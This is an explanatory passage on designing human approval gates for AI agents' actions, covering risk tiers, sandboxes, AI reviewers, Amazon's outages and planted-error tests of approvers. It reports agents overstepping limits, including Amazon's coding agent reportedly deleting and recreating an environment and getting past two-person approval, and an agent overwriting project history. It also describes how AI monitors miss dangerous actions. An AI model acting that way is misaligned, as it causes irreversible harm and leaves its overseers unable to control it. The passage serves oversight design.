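Tracing can also create a new moral crumple zone if the owner has to answer for a script they never saw and couldn't have stopped. And it may miss the underlying cause. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon traced one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the log ended with the engineer's name, the wiki page would stay uncorrected and could mislead someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a fuller record that links the source data to the agent's decision and the action's effect.

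### Giving an approver a real job

When the furniture company's agent proposes to pay €48,000 into a new bank account, the request should go to a named person at each gate, with a named deputy to cover holidays. If it goes to "Finance" as a whole, everyone there can leave it to someone else. Software should pick the person from those who are qualified and have time, since employees who choose their own approver may pick an overworked expert or a friend.

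Each approver should also have a specific question to answer. The purchasing manager might answer "Does the payment match the order and the invoice?", and the accountant "Who confirmed this bank account, and how?" The accountant then can't rely on the purchasing manager's approval, because it doesn't cover the bank account. But this leaves only one person checking the amount. If a wrong amount is the bigger danger, both should check it separately. Each should also be free to reject the payment for reasons outside their question.

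The agent shouldn't be able to take a rejected payment to another approver. A manager who overrules the accountant should have to do so under their own name, give a reason, and take over responsibility for the payment. The approver also needs enough time to review each request. At five minutes each, forty requests take more than three hours. If the accountant has one hour, the company should send about twelve, and the rest should wait or go to someone else. A request that nobody has reviewed by the deadline shouldn't count as approved.

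Finally, each approver should get individual feedback, because in the chemical-plant experiments even expecting it reduced loafing. Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting deliberate errors into the system and pointing them out to people who overlook them. Feedback should cover good checks as well as misses. If the accountant phones the supplier about a suspicious account and the account turns out to be genuine, the manager should still say that calling was right, even though the payment will be a day late.

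## Choosing the approvals for each kind of agent action

The furniture company's accountant has time to phone a supplier about a suspicious bank account only if routine payments stay out of the queue. A rule such as "two approvals for everything" fills the queue with them. The company could instead choose approvals for each kind of action. It would sort the actions, make as many as possible safe to run without human approval, give the rest one approver, and only then consider where a second would help. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, but separate findings on checking and workload support it, as do companies' reports about their own agents.

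### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

For each kind of action, the company should ask how much damage the worst plausible mistake would do, and whether anyone could undo it after noticing. A mistake that costs money can be easier to undo than one that doesn't. If an agent pays a regular supplier €900 twice, the supplier can deduct the extra payment from the next invoice. But if it sends an email that shows 4,000 customers each other's addresses, nobody can take that back, even though the email cost nothing to send.

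Singapore's government framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual agent behaviour, and limits set by the user. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the framework in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The trigger for unusual behaviour can catch actions that are harmful only in large numbers, such as the fortieth refund in an hour.

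Bengio and colleagues also describe how several products divide actions into levels. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's account of auto mode.

| Product | Levels |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent | Asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences; makes the user watch on sensitive sites such as email; refuses some high-risk tasks |
| Amazon's Bedrock Agents | Asks the user to confirm a straightforward action; hands over actions where a person needs to change the details or add information |
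| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Lets a person approve, edit or reject an action, under rules the developer can set for each tool |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Runs actions that only read or search; runs edits inside the project folder, which people can review and reverse later; sends almost everything else to a second model |

None of these levels requires a second person. A company that wants two approvals has to add them elsewhere, for example in GitHub's rules for merging code or in the bank's payment software.

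Fixed rules are the simplest way to sort actions, and people can check them. But a rule about "delete" commands applies equally to a temporary file and a customer database, so rules should refer to what an action affects. A company with plenty of data on past failures can predict risk instead. Meta has a model that estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A company with such a model could send only the flagged changes to a second approver. A small company with three incidents a year has too little data to train one and will have to use rules. Either way, the agent's own risk rating shouldn't decide who reviews its work.

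### Making actions safe without asking anyone

Many actions need no approval if the company limits what those actions can affect. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment where an agent's commands can't reach real files or systems. It works even when nobody is paying attention, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A spending limit caps the loss from a wrong payment. It should apply to the daily total as well as to each payment, or an agent can lose just as much through many small payments.

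Undo works well for files and records. For instance, the shop's database could keep deleted accounts for 30 days. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud recommends bundling an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as one unit. But undo works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it can't reverse a leak once people have seen the data. Automated tests are quick and run the same checks every time, but they find only the faults that someone thought to test for.

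A company can also give notice of an action, let it go ahead if nobody objects within, say, four hours, and later audit a sample of these actions. This takes far less of people's time than approving each one. It fits actions that would do little harm if everyone ignored the notice, because silence lets them through.

Meta uses several of these measures together. The number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta therefore built RADAR, a system that can release low-risk changes without a human reviewer. An agent's change normally has to pass fixed safety rules, the risk model and a review by a language model. It then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Meta's coding agent works from standard task descriptions, and changes made from a description qualify only after 60 days with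 no incidents and few reversals. Each description also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. People can release some low-risk changes they wrote themselves immediately and get a human review afterwards.

Purely mechanical edits, such as renaming a function everywhere, can go without individual review because somebody has already vetted the rule that produces them. Other companies could copy this approach. For example, carefully approving a refund rule once may protect customers better than approving 300 refunds that follow it.

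By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks the safest changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause. To learn what human review would have added, Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

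### One approver, with or without an AI reviewer first

Each action that remains should go to one named person, and an AI reviewer can reduce how many that person sees. In Anthropic's early tests of auto mode, a fast filter missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage that re-examined the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

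Auto mode uses both stages to avoid interrupting the user. A company could instead send everything the fast filter flags to a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, that person would get about 94 requests. If they still missed 30% of the harmful ones, about 3.5 harmful actions would get through each month, compared with 3.0 if they read all 1,000. They would read less than a tenth as many actions, and about one in ten would be harmful rather than one in a hundred, which should make harm easier to spot. The filter's miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be noticeably higher.

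Anthropic's results also suggest asking the user "Did you ask for this?" rather than "Is this command safe?", because the user knows what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the AI reviewer, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

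AI review before human review is spreading in software teams. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer, which can comment but not approve. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults in the released code. Deitke's *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026) reports that a bot that assesses the risk of each change at the language-learning company Duolingo helped cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12 without more defects. The team that builds Claude Code now decides by risk which changes need human approval, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

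However, people may stop looking for problems once the AI reports that it found none. A company worried about this can run the AI reviewer after the person has recorded a decision. The AI can then catch what the person missed without influencing their review, but it doesn't save them any reading.

### When a second approver is worth having

Before adding a second approver, the company should name something that person could notice or would say that the first approver might not. The second approver may have different information, such as an accountant who can see the ledger, different expertise, such as a database engineer who knows what a script will delete, or different interests, such as someone who gains nothing if the payment goes out.

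If the only reason to add a second approver is that they might be more careful, the money is usually better spent giving the first approver more time. Two similar people can still catch more than one person can, as the pairs searching mammogram-like images did, but they tend to miss the same hard cases. That smaller gain may justify a second approver when the potential harm is large and irreversible.

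Having the two approve in sequence makes sense when the first person often changes the request. For example, if the purchasing manager corrects the amount, the accountant should see the corrected payment. A sequence also spares an expensive specialist from reading requests that a colleague would reject, though there are usually few of those. Otherwise, asking both at once is faster, and neither person has an earlier approval to rely on.

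The company must also make sure that the agent can't act without the approvals. If the agent's login lets it release payments directly, requiring two approvers doesn't protect the company.

### What surveys of software teams found about outside approval

Many companies send important software changes for approval to a *change advisory board*, a group outside the team that wrote them. The 2019 survey report from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, linked approval by a board or an outside senior manager to slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

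DORA's explanation is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. It therefore warns against adding approvals after a failure. It recommends combining review by a colleague during development with automated tests, and scrutinizing high-risk changes more closely.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at financial firms had approved over 90% of the major changes it reviewed from 2019. At some firms the board hadn't rejected a single change, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Yet major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suggested the boards' work was closer to "flight control" than checking. Such a board can still help by stopping two teams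 from changing the same system on the same night. Teams may also withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, so the approval rate doesn't prove that the boards caught nothing.

Surveys can't establish that boards cause poor performance. A company with fragile systems may create a board because its changes keep failing. DORA's performance ratings also count speed, so a slow approval step lowers a company's rating even if it stops some bad changes. And boards could still affect failure rates even though the surveys found no link.

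Other industry research is more favorable to formal processes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability, though it adds that companies often apply heavy processes to low-risk changes. A survey by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, found that when teams needed outside approval, chains that included the team's own manager worked better than a single outside approval. The extra step made the process faster, apparently because other departments respond faster to a manager whose checks they trust. But the other department may also be relying on the manager's check instead of making its own.

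DORA's survey predates today's coding agents, and it compares outside approvers with colleagues close to the work, not one approver with two. It is a reason to avoid outside approvers who review everything, but not to avoid an accountant who examines 20 unusual payments a week.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

Amazon added reviews after several outages, though much about the case is disputed. In December 2025, part of its cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access and said the same could have happened with any tool. It also said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

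Both accounts could be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action that somebody's mistake allows it to carry out. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to release changes but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If that is right, the agent bypassed the two approvals Amazon already required, and adding a third at the same point would have made no difference.

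Mandatory peer review for production access, the safeguard Amazon named afterwards, might address this if it means that a colleague checks who gets access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages, one of which reportedly cost 6.3 million orders. Amazon denies reports that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. It told Rogelberg that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. But Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the outages, and that the reference was deleted before a meeting.

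Amazon probably did add approvals for critical systems, whether or not it ever planned a rule for AI-assisted changes in particular. The evidence for this broader change is better. Documents obtained by CNBC mention "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the 90-day reset of critical systems brought extra approvals, along with more documentation and automated checks.

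The 90 days should have ended by the summer, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published what the extra reviewers caught. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported new guidelines that judge engineers more by results for customers than by how much AI they use, but these don't show what the reviewers caught either. Even a fall in outages wouldn't show that the approvals worked, because the reset introduced documentation and automated checks at the same time. In its public correction, Amazon said its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far an error can spread would help even when every reviewer misses it.

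### Limiting the queue and settling disagreements

The company should limit how many requests each approver gets, based on the time they have. Requests over the limit can wait, which is safe but slow, or go to a deputy, which is faster but requires another qualified person. The company can also cap how much the agent proposes, as Meta does, so that the queue never builds up. If the queue reaches the limit every week, more actions need a spending cap or a way to undo them.

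Bengio and colleagues find growing support for relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. But even after 300 actions without an incident, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for €20 refunds, but not for deleting databases. The record should also start again with each new version of the model.

Finally, there needs to be a rule for when two approvers disagree. The simplest is that one rejection blocks the action. This suits actions that could cause irreversible harm, but it also blocks many sound ones. Alternatively, a third person can decide. In the earlier calculation, this blocked far fewer sound actions but let through more than twice as many harmful ones. That may be worthwhile for discounts or draft contracts. For a payment to a new account, the rejection should stand until someone supplies the missing evidence, such as the supplier's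 confirmation by phone. The person who launched the agent shouldn't settle the disagreement.

### A payments agent with 500 actions a week

Suppose the furniture company's agent proposes 500 payments a week, and the purchasing manager and the accountant must both approve every one. At five minutes per payment, each would need almost 42 hours a week, so in practice they approve payments without properly checking them.

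The company sorts the payments into three classes. In a typical week, 380 are routine, meaning they are for up to €1,000 and go to a known supplier's usual account. Another 100 are ordinary, meaning they are for between €1,000 and €20,000 and also go to a usual account. The remaining 20 are high-risk because they exceed €20,000 or go to a new account.

Software compares each routine payment with the order, the delivery record and earlier invoices. The 360 that match go out that evening unless someone cancels them first, and a person later audits 18. A daily limit per supplier stops anyone from splitting a large payment into small ones. The 20 routine payments that don't match and the 100 ordinary payments each go to one approver. The purchasing manager and the accountant both review the 20 high-risk payments, separately and at the same time.

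Each of them has an hour a day, which is enough for 60 reviews a week. The new design requires 178 reviews a week, so a bookkeeper does some of them.

| Reviews per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | 500 | 60 (20 high-risk, 40 others) |
| Accountant | 500 | 60 (20 high-risk, 40 others) |
| Bookkeeper | 0 | 58 (40 others, 18 audits) |
| Total | 1,000 | 178 |

To estimate the effect on losses, suppose five payments a month are bad: two routine payments of €500 each, two ordinary payments of €5,000 each and one high-risk payment of €50,000. Assume that a fresh approver misses 30% of bad payments, that each approver's misses are independent of the others', and that the matching software stops half of the bad routine payments and sends them to an approver. Under the old design, two people each read 100 requests a day in the same order, and the model of tiring approvers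 gives a miss rate of 43%.

| | Bad payments let through each month | Money lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals for everything, approvers tire | 2.2 | €26,000 |
| Two approvals for everything, approvers never tire | 0.5 | €5,500 |
| New design | 2.0 | €8,200 |

The new design lets through almost as many bad payments as the old one does with tired approvers, but most of them are small, so the company loses less than a third as much. If people never tired, requiring two approvals for everything would prevent more losses, but the approvals would take up two full-time jobs.

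The result depends most on the high-risk payments. If the accountant missed everything the purchasing manager missed, losses would rise to about €18,700 a month. The accountant's independent check therefore saves about €10,500 a month, or roughly €120 per high-risk payment reviewed. A second approval for the ordinary payments would save only about €5 per review, little more than the cost of the reviewer's time and the occasional wrongly blocked payment.

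## Testing whether each approval catches anything

The accountant's check on high-risk payments saves the furniture company about €10,500 a month if the accountant catches 70% of the bad payments that the purchasing manager misses. But the 70% is an assumption, and the approval log can't confirm it because it records each person's decision without showing whether it was correct.

As with Claude Code's permission prompts, an approval rate near 100% fits both a good agent with careful approvers and approvers who read nothing.

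### What the log can show

Decision times are most useful for catching approvals given without reading. Someone who approves a 300-line script in two seconds can't have read it. A longer time is only weak evidence of careful review, since the circuit-board inspectors who missed more defects looked for just as long as the others. Being faster than another reviewer doesn't prove carelessness either. The second inspectors in Cymek's nonblinded experiment were quicker than the first but didn't find significantly fewer targets.

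*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends watching for trends instead. Warning signs include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't rise when the agent's actions get more complex, and approvers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes go up. The paper warns that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. For example, an accountant who knows that the company times reviews can leave a request open without reading it.

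Approvers' written reasons can help show whether a falling rejection rate comes from a better agent or a less careful approver. A reason such as "The account number differs from the last six invoices" shows that somebody checked the number against those invoices.

Disagreements between approvers are more informative, if someone finds out who was right. Suppose two approvers separately review every request for a year, and a third person confirms that 75 of the actions they rejected were harmful. Both approvers rejected 40 of these, only the first rejected 20, and only the second rejected 15. The second approver therefore caught 15 harmful actions that the company would otherwise have missed.

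The company can also use these numbers to estimate how many harmful actions got past both approvers. The second approver caught 40 of the 60 that the first caught, or two thirds. If the second also catches two thirds of what the first misses, then the 15 that only the second caught imply that the first missed 22.5, and about 7.5 got past both. But this assumes that the two approvers' misses are independent, which is what the company wants to find out. If they tend to miss the same actions, the true number is higher, and the company can't tell from the log how much higher.

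### Planting errors in the queue

Planted errors solve this problem because the company knows the right answer in advance. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, suggests something similar. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to make sure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. For a chain of approvals, the test could work like this:

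1. Make realistic bad actions. The company could copy a genuine payment and change the bank account, or recreate a past incident. Each planted error should come with the kind of confident summary the agent usually writes. Adding some sound but unusual actions lets the company measure false rejections too.
2. Make sure that the bad actions can't run. The software that releases payments should refuse every planted one, whatever the approvers decide, and someone should try this out with a one-cent payment first. An approver might also phone the supplier about a planted bank account, so the tool should reveal the test before they contact anyone outside the company.
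3. Mix them in at a low rate. At 3%, an approver with 100 requests a day gets 60 planted errors in about 20 working days.
4. Record each approver's decision and reason separately. If the accountant rejects a payment with a wrong bank account because the cost code is missing, that isn't a catch.
5. Tell each approver what they caught and missed, but only after both have decided. Otherwise the first could warn the second.

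Small queues make the third step difficult. The accountant reviews only 20 high-risk payments a week, so planting errors in 3% of them would take 100 weeks to reach 60 errors. Planting two a week would take 30 weeks, but the accountant would then see about nine planted errors a month and only one real bad payment. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the accountant would probably catch more during the test than before it.

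Someone outside the approvers' department should run the test. In 2016, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported on a programme in which role players tried to get prohibited items through airport security. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had found the pass rates unreliable, and GAO pointed to testing by an independent contractor. Somebody also has to collect the results. GAO found that US airports hadn't sent in complete data from another test, partly because of incompatible software, and this limited the data's use for training.

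### False threats in airport X-rays

That other test was *threat image projection*, the best-studied use of planted errors. Software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the X-ray again without the fake image, in case the bag also contains a real threat. An approver who rejects a planted change to a genuine payment should likewise get the original payment to review.

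*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their score. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, fewer than their scores on the projected threats would suggest. A company that plants errors can therefore expect to learn who checks well, but also to overestimate somewhat how well everyone checks.

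Planted threats may also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 68.7% of the real targets without planted ones and 74.4% with them. The benefit didn't clearly depend on feedback, but the paper still recommends giving it, partly because people who miss a planted target otherwise never learn that it was there. However, a quarter of the images in the test block were planted, far more than a company would want in its queue.

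Evidence from airports themselves is thinner. The same paper cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that hadn't. Performance data from the US system are classified, so outsiders can't easily check them. At the European airport, officers found more of the projected threats over the years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

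### Has anyone tried this with agents?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors, which it calls *canaries*, in an agent's output. If the person overseeing the agent misses one, the company could give them a break, move them to another task or retrain them. The paper argues that this works even when someone's judgement has already deteriorated, because it doesn't rely on them to notice the decline. It cites airport studies as support but reports no trial with people who approve agents' actions.

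Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands comes close to testing whether each approval catches anything. But one command per tester is too few to compare individuals, and nobody reviewed the commands that the testers had approved. Companies may run longer tests internally without publishing them.

### An example with 60 planted errors

Suppose a company plants 60 errors in a chain with two approvers. The first approver passes 18, or 30%. The second approver receives those 18 and passes 12, or 67%. In an earlier test with the same kinds of error, the second approver worked alone and passed only 30%.

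The 67% is imprecise because it comes from only 18 errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 84%, but even 44% is well above 30%. If the second approver's true miss rate on these errors were 30%, a result at least this bad would occur in only about one test in 700. Twelve errors got past both people, compared with the five or six expected if their misses were independent. A 67% miss rate is close to what the dependence equations give for high dependence.

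Either the second approver relies heavily on the first, or the first catches the easy errors and misses the hard ones. The company needs to know which, because hiding the first approval from the second approver would reduce that reliance but wouldn't make hard errors easier to catch.

So far, the second approver has seen only errors that the first one missed. The company should instead give them a random sample of all 60, including those the first approver caught, and hide the first approver's decisions. The second approver may remember the 18 errors from the first test, so the company should make a fresh set of 60. Suppose the first approver again passes 18, and the second gets a random 40 of the 60. On average, the sample will contain 12 errors that the first approver missed and 28 that the first approver caught. These are the results to expect:

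| If the second approver did badly because | Misses among the 12 the first missed | Misses among the 28 the first caught | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first approver passes on the hard errors | 8 | 4 | 12 of 40 |
| Seeing an approval makes the second approver less careful | 4 | 8 | 12 of 40 |
| The second approver checks everything less carefully when a colleague also checks | 8 | 19 | 27 of 40 |

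If the errors that get past the first approver are the hard ones, the second will miss most of them even without knowing that anyone approved them. The company then needs a second approver with different information or expertise. If the second approver was missing errors because they saw the first approval, they will catch many more of the first approver's misses once that approval is hidden, and the company should keep it hidden. If the second approver misses two thirds of all errors, including those the first caught, individual feedback may help. A shorter queue may also help, since an overloaded approver would produce the same result.

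Real results will often be less clear. If the second approver misses six of the 12 errors, the company can't tell whether the errors were hard to spot or the approval was distracting. Both could be true, and the company would need to plant more errors to find out.

### When to keep, rebuild or remove a gate

The second approver caught six of the 18 errors that reached them, or 33%, with an interval of about 16% to 56%. Whether that is enough depends on what the gate costs and how much harm reaches it:

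break-even catch rate = monthly cost of the gate ÷ monthly harm that gets past the earlier gates.

Suppose that at the furniture company, a review takes five minutes of someone's time at €40 an hour. Suppose also that the first approver, who may be the purchasing manager, misses 30% of bad payments, and that the second approver wrongly blocks 5% of sound payments, at a cost of €20 each.

| | High-risk payments | Ordinary payments |
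|---|---|---|
| Second reviews a month | 87 | 433 |
| Monthly cost of the second gate | €375 | €1,900 |
| Monthly losses that get past the first approver | €15,000 | €3,000 |
| Break-even catch rate | 2.5% | 63% |

The company can then compare the break-even rate with the interval from the test:

- Keep the gate if even the lower end of the interval is above the break-even rate.
- Remove it if even the upper end is below, unless rebuilding could plausibly raise the catch rate enough.
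- Plant more errors if the break-even rate falls inside the interval.
- Rebuild the gate if the random sample shows that the approver could catch many more errors under different conditions, and then test it again with new errors.

By this rule, the company should keep the second gate for high-risk payments, because even a 16% catch rate would easily cover its cost. It should also try to rebuild that gate, which at a 33% catch rate saves about €5,000 a month instead of the expected €10,500. If the second approver for ordinary payments does equally badly, the company should remove that gate, since even a 56% catch rate is below the break-even rate. Rebuilding it would achieve little, because a second approver who caught 70% would barely cover the cost.

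The rule applies to approvals meant to catch mistakes. A company can't drop a legally required approval because it did poorly in a test. It should also be slow to drop one that deters fraud, because planting mistakes doesn't measure how much fraud the approval deters. After removing an approval, the company should keep planting mistakes at the one that remains, since the remaining approver may become more or less careful.

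### Objections to planted errors

Approvers may learn to recognise the planted errors. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images from their airport. The officers judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. Some threats seemed to pass through solid objects, and officers interviewed beforehand mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one.

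The flaws mattered less than this suggests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other officers search the same images. They estimated that officers at the airport would miss 12.8% of projected threats, rather than the actual 11.7%, if none of the threats were badly aligned with the other items. Simple, uncluttered baggage made a bigger difference, as detection was about 10 percentage points lower without those images. A company should therefore worry less about small flaws in its planted errors than about making the errors too obvious. It should also replace them regularly, starting with those everybody catches.

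Approvers may also come to think every suspicious request is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that airport security officers who see threats only as projected false images may assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no such image. An approver might similarly reject a real attack, assume it was planted and tell nobody. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious action, and the company should occasionally send a harmless imitation of a bad action through the whole process, without the usual test software. Such tests can also reveal gates that don't work or don't exist. Covert tests at US airports in 2015 found "layers of security simply missing", according to testimony before the U.S. Congress.

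Approvers may also resent being tested, especially if the results affect their pay or their job. It would be unfair to use the results that way after only 60 planted errors, because the scores would still depend too much on luck. Buser and colleagues measure a score's *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. For airport baggage officers, about 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, and by the formula they used, 60 would give only about 0.58. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took 214 threats on average. These numbers are only a guide, because approvers of agent actions may differ from each other more or less than airport officers do. The company should tell approvers in advance that it plants errors, and use the early results to judge the gate rather than individual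 approvers. Some baggage officers have said that the false threats made their work more engaging, so resentment isn't inevitable.

The time the test takes is a smaller problem. If two approvers both spend five minutes on each of the 60 errors, the reviews take ten hours. Creating the errors takes another 30 hours, at half an hour each. At €40 an hour, the whole test costs about €1,600, which is reasonable for a gate that might save €10,500 a month but not for one that covers small refunds.

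Nobody can plant a failure they haven't thought of, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In another of the letter-search experiments, planting targets of only one kind didn't help people find the other kind at all. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do research, argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people. The errors that remain will then tend to be ones people don't spot. An approver who catches 90% of planted errors could therefore catch a much smaller share of an agent's own.

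A company can roughly estimate the difference by keeping a few kinds of planted error secret and recording whether approvers catch each kind the first time they see it. It should also pick some approved actions at random each month and have someone investigate them thoroughly, comparing the agent's account with the raw record of what it did. Any new kind of mistake found this way can go into the next set of planted errors.
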